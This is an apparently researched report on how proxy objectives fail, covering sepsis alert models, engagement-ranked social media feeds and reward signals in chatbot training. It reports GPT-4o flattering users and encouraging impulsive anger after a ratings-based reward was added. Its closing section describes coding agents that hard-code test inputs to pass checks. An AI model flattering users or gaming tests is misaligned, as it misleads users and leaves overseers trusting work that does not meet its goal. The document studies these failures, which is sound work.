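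The AUCs are also high partly because about 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and who are relatively easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 for Sepsis-3 and 0.84 for SEP-1. The SEP-1 figure is the most comparable to the 0.63 that the 2021 Michigan study found for the first version in hospitalised patients, and it still suggests a real improvement.

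The definition of sepsis also affects the test for clinicians' suspicion. Dutta and colleagues concluded that version 2 did not degrade significantly when they discarded scores from after clinicians had recognised sepsis. But for Sepsis-3, they had set the onset of sepsis at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic order, so discarding scores from after those orders could change little. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they discarded scores from after the first lactate order, which is not part of the definition.

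That fall may exaggerate the problem. A summary measure of the alerts' precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time, which suggests that the restriction left a group with more sepsis, where ranking patients is harder. Wong and colleagues kept all patients in the comparison and moved the cut-off to the lactate order only for those who had a lactate order. They found a drop of at most 0.02. Their result is the better evidence that version 2 can warn clinicians before they act, at least about patients they eventually treat.

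### When experts disagree about the outcome

In the hospital cost case, blood pressure and laboratory results gave investigators a measure of illness that both sides could accept, but sepsis has no such measure. The three definitions disagree because their designers had different aims. Sepsis-3 broadly includes patients with suspected infection, while the Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotic treatment to exclude doubtful cases. More patient records would make the figures for each definition more precise but would not show which definition is right.

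By all three definitions, most of the patients flagged by version 2 at Mass General Brigham did not have sepsis, so the high share of false alarms doesn't depend on which of the three is used. Random audits of patient records could reduce the uncertainty further if they included patients who never received antibiotics and the reviewing doctors didn't see the model's scores. These audits could find cases that Sepsis-3 excludes by definition, but reviewers would still sometimes disagree and would lack results for tests that nobody ordered.

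Another approach is to measure whether the alarm helps patients. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Siwicki describes a study by MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University in which alerts from Epic's model led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. An alarm that only repeats what a doctor already suspects might still have these effects, for example by prompting a colleague to prepare the drugs sooner. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics, so the benefit may depend on how a hospital uses the alerts.

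Even death rates can mislead if researchers count deaths only among patients diagnosed with sepsis. Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of death among these patients after their hospital introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues caution that greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 diagnosed patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff also diagnose 50 patients with mild sepsis who all survive, the rate falls to 13%, even though no additional lives were saved. Comparing deaths among all admitted patients, with and without the alarm, would avoid this error.

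A hospital still must choose a definition before it can train the model or set a threshold, and regulators may not use the same one. Version 2 is trained using Sepsis-3, Medicare requires hospitals to report quality using SEP-1, and a proposed national measure of hospital deaths uses the Adult Sepsis Event.

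## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Nobody records whether people were glad to have seen a post, so checking a social media feed against its goal requires asking its users. Several groups of academics have done this without help from the platforms. They pay volunteers to install a browser extension that can read the posts on a web page, and then survey the volunteers. Some extensions also rearrange the posts.

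### How a feed ranks posts

Platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, which covers actions such as liking, replying, sharing and lingering. A model estimates how likely the user is to take each action on each post, and the platform adds up the estimates with weights:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action and w₁ is the weight the platform gives it. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of action, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). In code the company published that year, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*).

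Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a cousin's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. For a politician's insult, the chances are 2% and 1%. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.027 = 0.127 and the insult scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29. The insult ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

The platforms say that ranking serves the user. Facebook's *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) describes the aim as showing people the stories "an individual person most wants to see", and adds that this is good for business because interested people spend more time on the site. Engagement is a proxy for what users want. A common reason for choosing it, which Ziv Epstein gave in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), is that it "is easy to measure". The proxy fails when people respond to a post because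 it angers them.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around a measure called meaningful social interactions (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the change would strengthen bonds between friends and family and improve users' well-being, even if they spent less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the company also had a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

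An internal note described by Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction with a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or word-like units. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's insult of five different words would earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, while the same stranger's like would earn 0.3.

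Staff had a little over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how many new posts the recipients would write. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society noted that the survey apparently didn't ask about the content of the posts or comments. People may value comments from others but still dislike a feed full of quarrels.

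### What Facebook's staff found

Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had worked by its own measures. It had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those of distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. So within months of the launch, Facebook had outcome data that conflicted with its objective.

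That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a post about things white people say, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them hostile. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's researchers looked into the claim and reported in a November 2018 memo that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. They also examined 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since a shocking story can attract both. The memo nonetheless concluded that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did not appear to be "aligned with our mission".

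Political parties were adapting too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had caused its posts to go from 50% to 80% negative. This is the party's own account of its motives, but researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India.

Staff proposed several repairs, including weakening a part of the formula that promoted posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. After tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content, Facebook did it for civic and health information in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending the repair, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But by her account, he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so Facebook would have judged the repair by the same objective it was meant to correct.

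The best-known detail of Facebook's ranking became the weight it gave the "angry" emoji. Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. The Cato Institute fairly objected that this rule did not favour anger, since it applied equally to "love", which people used 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". But comments were worth six times as much as any emoji, so a post that started an argument could still earn many more points than one that people simply approved of. Facebook later cut "angry" to 1.5 points and planned to reduce it to zero from about October 2020.

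The public began to learn of this in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published its first reports on Facebook's internal documents. The whistleblower Frances Haugen had disclosed documents to the US financial regulator, and her lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress. A group of 17 news organisations obtained those copies, and more details came out in October. Facebook replied that it had researched and tested MSI before launch, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. The second point is relevant to the charge that Facebook divided society, but not to the surveys in which users said their feeds had got worse.

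### Comparing two timelines on Twitter

Milli and colleagues ran such a comparison from outside Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online survey platform. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for them. An overlay hid the page during collection so that participants wouldn't see the tweets early. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological timeline reflects the user's choice of accounts but not the ranking.

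Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they reported the emotions the author expressed, the emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about that side. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses.

The table gives the average difference between the engagement timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary).

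| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement timeline also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (+0.24) and left readers feeling worse about them (−0.17). Readers felt slightly happier as well as angrier, contrary to one of the researchers' predictions. The results were similar when the researchers used the language model GPT-4 instead of the participants to judge the tweets' content.

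For political tweets, the engagement ranking failed by the platforms' own standard, because people wanted the tweets it chose less than their contacts' most recent tweets. For tweets in general, it did slightly better than the chronological list. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so a company that looked only at usage would have considered it a clear success.

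The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured each timeline at a single moment. The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, since people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. If the ranking had already led users to follow angrier accounts, the comparison would understate the ranking's effect.

### Replies as a source of misaligned posts

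Epstein and colleagues tried to identify which kind of engagement was responsible. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and measured how important 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, were to each person. A language model identified the same values in posts from the accounts these users followed. The researchers then tested which of these posts X was more likely to promote to the "For You" feed.

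The study used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when they are opposites. The correlation between people's own values and those in the posts available from the accounts they followed averaged 0.30. The correlation between people's own values and the values X amplified was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

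Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies did not, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, yet X's published weights favoured them heavily. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with a post, the model then predicts more replies from them to such posts, and the feed shows them more. Their evidence for this was thin because it came from 961 actions by 149 people.

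Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, and that this had reduced ragebait about tenfold. Bier gave no data for the size of the reduction, but his account of the cause matches the outsiders' hypothesis.

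### Re-ranking real feeds without the platform

Audits like these compare feeds but don't show what would happen if a platform ranked posts differently. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X during the 2024 US election campaign. Their browser extension intercepted each "For You" feed before it appeared and sent it to a server, where a language model screened posts for partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The server returned the feed in a new order about three seconds later.

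The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days. For the next seven, the extension altered the feeds of everyone outside the control groups. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the site, though these effects had faded by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

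Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 users over six months. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, three of which they chose through a competition among researchers. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another inserted articles from 95 credible news organisations with varied political leanings.

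On average, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. They also lowered an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small amount. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and this result was barely significant by the usual threshold, so it may be due to chance. But all five alternatives had effects in the same direction, and the shift resembles the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

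Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Outside interference with a feed ranked by engagement should normally reduce use, so X's ranking seems not to have maximized the time users spent there, at least on desktop computers.

Researchers can also build the engagement ranking themselves, so they know its formula. In an experiment described by Northwestern (2026), a team compared three feeds: one with a ranking modelled on those of X and Meta, one in chronological order, and one that reduced the influence of extreme users. Over two months and about 20 million posts, the third feed exposed people to less toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform.

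### The 2020 election studies

The largest body of contrary evidence comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. In one, Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. This lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. In other experiments, removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources also had no effect on polarisation.

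Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching a ranking off cannot reveal what it did when it was first switched on. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. They didn't need access to X's systems, because X let users choose between the two feeds and they could pay people to stay on one.

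People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their political views. Among those who started with the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched had also started following more conservative activists. If people keep following such accounts after the ranking is turned off, their feeds may continue to influence them, which would explain a null result like Meta's.

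This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways that statistical adjustments missed. X in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020. Gauthier and colleagues agree with the Meta studies on partisan hostility, since switching the ranking on had no more effect than switching it off.

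Another explanation, from Piccardi and colleagues, is that a chronological feed changes many things at once and can still contain plenty of hostile posts, whereas their extension targeted those posts, moving them far down the feed. Milli and colleagues add that an experiment on individual users cannot measure how a ranking changes what publishers and politicians write for everyone. For example, the Polish party's posts would have been just as negative in a participant's chronological feed.

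The Meta studies are good evidence that a few months without engagement ranking does little to change the attitudes of people who already use the platform. They are much weaker evidence about whether the objective is right. A feed can show people posts they would rather not see without changing how they feel about the other party. Facebook had also promised its users meaningful contact, which political attitudes don't measure.

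### Whether users know what is good for them

If engagement is a poor proxy, one alternative is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each participant said they most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty in the study. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

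People may really prefer a feed that flatters their own group. Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the values study, told Stanford that feeds shouldn't "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with". The problem may be smaller on a real platform, which has far more than twenty posts to choose from, including civil ones from opponents. Milli and colleagues found that breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without adding tweets from the reader's own side, but this remedy relies on the researchers' judgement about what is good for users or society.

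Survey answers can also mislead because people may name the serious news they think they ought to read, or answer as carelessly as they click. Chatbots trained on users' ratings face the same difficulty. Behaviour does contain some information about what people value. In an internal Facebook document that Gizmodo published, an employee wrote that people like ranked feeds more than chronological ones and use the site less as soon as ranking stops, but that ranking also lowers the quality of their experience. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, adding news reduced partisan hostility but led users to report worse experiences on the platforms. That feed would be an improvement if the goal were a healthier public debate, but not if it were user satisfaction.

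Stated preferences are therefore best used to test whether a feed shows people what they want, as the platform promises. For this test, they must be independent of the engagement data, as the survey answers in Milli's audit were, but they don't have to measure what is good for users.

### What outsiders cannot measure

A browser extension can record which posts a person saw, in what order, and how they responded. Adding a survey lets researchers measure whether people wanted the posts and how their feelings changed over days or months. But most people use social media mainly on their phones, where the extensions in these experiments could not intervene. Researchers also see only the posts a platform delivers, not the full pool it chose from. When Piccardi and colleagues wanted to add hostile posts to people's feeds, they had to take them from other participants' feeds.

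The most important missing data are the ranking model's scores. Without them, it is hard to tell a wrong objective from an inaccurate prediction. A feed could be full of unwanted arguments because the platform gives replies too much weight, or because its model overestimates how often people will reply. An investigator with the scores could run the equal-score test, which compares how much users value political and other posts that have the same predicted engagement. X has published its weights, but the test also requires the model's predictions for each user and post. Researchers in Europe may be able to request these under EU law.

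These experiments also cannot measure long-term effects, because platforms can change their rankings during a study without telling anyone, and volunteers drop out. Stray and colleagues began with 17,095 people who installed the extension and received 3,739 responses to the final survey. An experiment on a few thousand users also cannot show how publishers would behave if the whole platform changed its ranking. Facebook's researchers could study that in 2018 because the company had changed the ranking for everyone and publishers were writing to complain.

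## Two reward errors found in ChatGPT after release

Chatbot developers treat user ratings as a sign of what people want, much as social media companies treat engagement. OpenAI has published accounts of two unwanted habits in ChatGPT that the company's own rewards helped to create. An update in April 2025 made the chatbot flatter its users, and models released from November 2025 onwards kept mentioning goblins. The flattery was far more serious, but OpenAI diagnosed the goblin habit more thoroughly.

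### How several rewards become one

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company trains ChatGPT. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the developers score each one and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

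What the model learns depends on the weight of each signal. OpenAI has not published its formula, but a simple version with two signals would be

R = (1 − w)P + wU

Here P is the developers' primary reward, U is predicted user approval, and w is the weight on U. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes two answers, one frank and one flattering.

| | Primary reward (P) | User approval (U) | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 0.4 |
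|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Once w passes one-third, training favours the flattering answer, although the primary reward still prefers the frank one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. One of the update's several changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong. The updated model also encouraged people's anger and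 urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model offline on sets of prepared questions. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new model, and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that users preferred one candidate version's answers and were more likely to come back daily when they had it. The A/B tests were poorly suited to exposing sycophancy because OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same kind of rating it had just trained the model to raise. The liver service's simulation probably had the same weakness.

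A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the candidate had "felt off", and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company put more weight on the favourable user data.

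Users began complaining as soon as the update was out. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The A/B tests missed the flattery, perhaps because a compliment can be pleasant in a single answer, whereas people who compared answers online could see that ChatGPT was praising everyone. Vocal users are not a representative sample, but their objection was not only a matter of taste, because the Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery.

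It is less certain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the flattery to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its published assessment, OpenAI said more cautiously that several changes may each have contributed. It reported no experiment in which it removed only the thumbs signal and retrained the model. The late-March version it restored was also sycophantic, so the new signal cannot explain all of the problem. Earlier versions may have learned from ratings in other ways, since the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), described such feedback as a regular part of its training.

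OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. These measures concern testing and release decisions and do not limit the weight of user ratings in training. By 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the company was piloting a pre-release check on anonymised conversations resembling real traffic.

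The company still had a commercial reason to please users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer model wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

### The reward that favoured goblins

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the instructions for one option, "Nerdy", were to be playful and undercut pretension. OpenAI used a separate reward to train the model in this style. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company discovered that this reward favoured metaphors about creatures.

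After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, and the figures didn't show what had caused them.

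When GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often in March 2026, staff looked at where the word appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the habit had come from a trend on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across ChatGPT. However, the personality's instructions to use playful language could explain part of the difference.

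Staff therefore used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the outputs containing those words. Comparing outputs for the same task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, might produce both more goblins and higher scores for unrelated reasons.

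This is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, though OpenAI did not publish the size of the score difference. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. A more precise test would be to replace "goblin" with "bug" in an output and score it again.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the personality was on, but the model also mentioned goblins when it was off. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions rose from 1 to 10 per hundred responses with the personality on, they might have risen from 1 to 10 per ten thousand with it off. OpenAI concluded that the model had carried the habit over from the Nerdy personality to its other responses.

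Training on the model's own writing could then strengthen the habit. Developers use some of a model's outputs as examples for further training, so a rewarded tic can end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in such data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

In March OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward from training, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention them. That the habit persisted fits OpenAI's explanation. A model trained from the start without the reward and free of the habit would be more direct confirmation, but OpenAI published its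 account too early to include one.

### What outsiders could find out

Users had noticed the goblins without any access to OpenAI's records. In the Hacker News discussion *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 estimated that "goblin" or "gremlin" appeared in more than half of their own conversations. Other users suggested that the model had picked up engineers' slang for unpredictable faults, or that the word was a watermark to identify AI text. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reported that the instruction to Codex became public because OpenAI had posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on April 28, the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

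An outside tester looked for the cause by asking five GPT models short questions, ten times each, and reported the results in *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G. The tester thought the results counted against a cause in training and leaned towards the idea that coding personas brought out the goblins. By OpenAI's account, this was wrong. Most of the questions asked for a one-word answer, so the models had little chance to use the metaphors in which the habit usually appeared.

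Better questions could have shown when goblins appeared, but not which reward had encouraged them. Identifying the reward required outputs from training and the score each reward had given them, which only OpenAI had. Similarly, users could demonstrate the flattery within hours, but they had no way of knowing that OpenAI had just added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Outsiders can also do little to check OpenAI's diagnosis. The New York Times's interviews support the main points of OpenAI's account of the flattery, but the explanation of the goblins rests on the company's own analysis.

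### Whether ratings track users' interests

The GPT-4o update raises a broader question about user ratings, which is whether people give higher marks to answers that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined this at Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. They used Claude models to look for three warning signs in conversations:

- The chatbot confirms false or unfounded beliefs, such as a user's conviction that the government is watching them.
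- The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as by sending a chatbot's messages to a partner word for word.

Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. The most common kind, confirming false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers also sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

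Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice. Many of these latter users had expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Low ratings can therefore indicate harm that users recognise, but users who don't realise the chatbot has misled them may be grateful for its answers.

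These results show that approval and signs of harm can occur together, but not that the harmful features caused the approval. Users who seek reassurance may give more thumbs-ups whatever answer they get, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker answer. People also choose whether to rate a conversation. Sharma and colleagues judged most of the harm from the conversations, without following users afterwards. They also acknowledge that people may really want to hand over some decisions.

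Developers often train on a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer, rather than on raw ratings. The researchers therefore tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the problem behaviour, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best answer from larger and larger sets. If the model favoured harmful answers, their share of the selected answers should have risen as the sets grew, but it neither rose nor fell substantially. This preference model did not reproduce the bias in users' ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either.

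### Experiments that followed users

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a chatbot's style from the effect of who chooses to use it. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, even though these answers harmed their judgement.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. People given the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people given the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point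 scale. The difference was small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory. They found no significant change in the time people spent with others. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 participants chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three.

Ratings can also be a poor guide to what the same people will think later. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it friendlier or more distant. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. Participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the month, participants found the friendlier versions no more helpful, but were sadder when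 conversations with them ended. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health from four weeks of use.

A developer who collected ratings only after the first session would therefore overestimate the lasting appeal of a friendly style. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had similarly said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had studied users' wellbeing with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) includes a month-long trial with 981 people, which measured loneliness, time spent with others, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more.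 But it is a reason to avoid treating users' daily return as a sign of benefit, which OpenAI did when it chose the April update.

### Donated chat logs

Outsiders can study real conversations if users donate them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, some found through a survey and others through a support organisation. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. The logs are a detailed record of severe cases, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether sycophancy was more common in these cases than in ordinary conversations.

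*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared users with different levels of depressive symptoms, linking 187,093 conversations from 766 people to a symptom questionnaire. In a subset weighted towards health topics, people with at least moderate symptoms sought support in 11.3% of conversations, against 5.3% for the others. But ChatGPT directed the two groups to professional help about equally often in conversations about health (16.9% and 16.0%). After adjusting for topic, model and other differences, the researchers found no robust sign that ChatGPT was more sycophantic towards people with more symptoms.

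The questionnaire covered only the two weeks before the survey, while the chat histories went back much further, so the data cannot show whether using ChatGPT made anyone's depression better or worse. To find out, researchers would need to measure symptoms repeatedly, starting before the conversations they wanted to evaluate.

Some users are more willing than others to donate their chats, which is another source of bias. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of the companion service Character.AI about their wellbeing, but only 237 of them also shared their chats. The researchers used a statistical correction for differences between those who shared and those who didn't. This can help, but it relies on assumptions about why people decline.

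Donated data can include ratings as well as conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used records that volunteers requested from OpenAI under European data protection law. The files listed the responses each volunteer had rated, although donating that list was optional. With enough donors, outsiders could check whether highly rated answers were less accurate, or whether the raters later regretted following the advice. They would still need OpenAI's training records to learn how much those ratings counted toward the reward.

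## Coding agents trained to pass tests

Developers of coding agents can check an agent's work by running it, so they depend less on user ratings than chatbot developers do. Most software projects come with automated tests, short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. In the simplest form of test-based training, an agent attempts a programming task and receives the reward

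R = 1 if its code passes every test, and R = 0 otherwise.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its *Research Update* (2025) that developers can reuse tests and run them quickly without human reviewers. Flattery also doesn't help an agent pass them. But tests measure only how the code behaves on the inputs the test writers chose.

Say a shop wants a function that calculates delivery charges from a price list, and the tests check parcels of 1, 5 and 20 kilograms. One agent writes code that applies the price list. Another writes code that recognises the three test weights and returns the expected charges, but gets every other parcel wrong. A third calculates all charges correctly but copies the price list into six files, so staff must edit all six whenever a price changes. All three agents pass the tests and receive a reward of 1.

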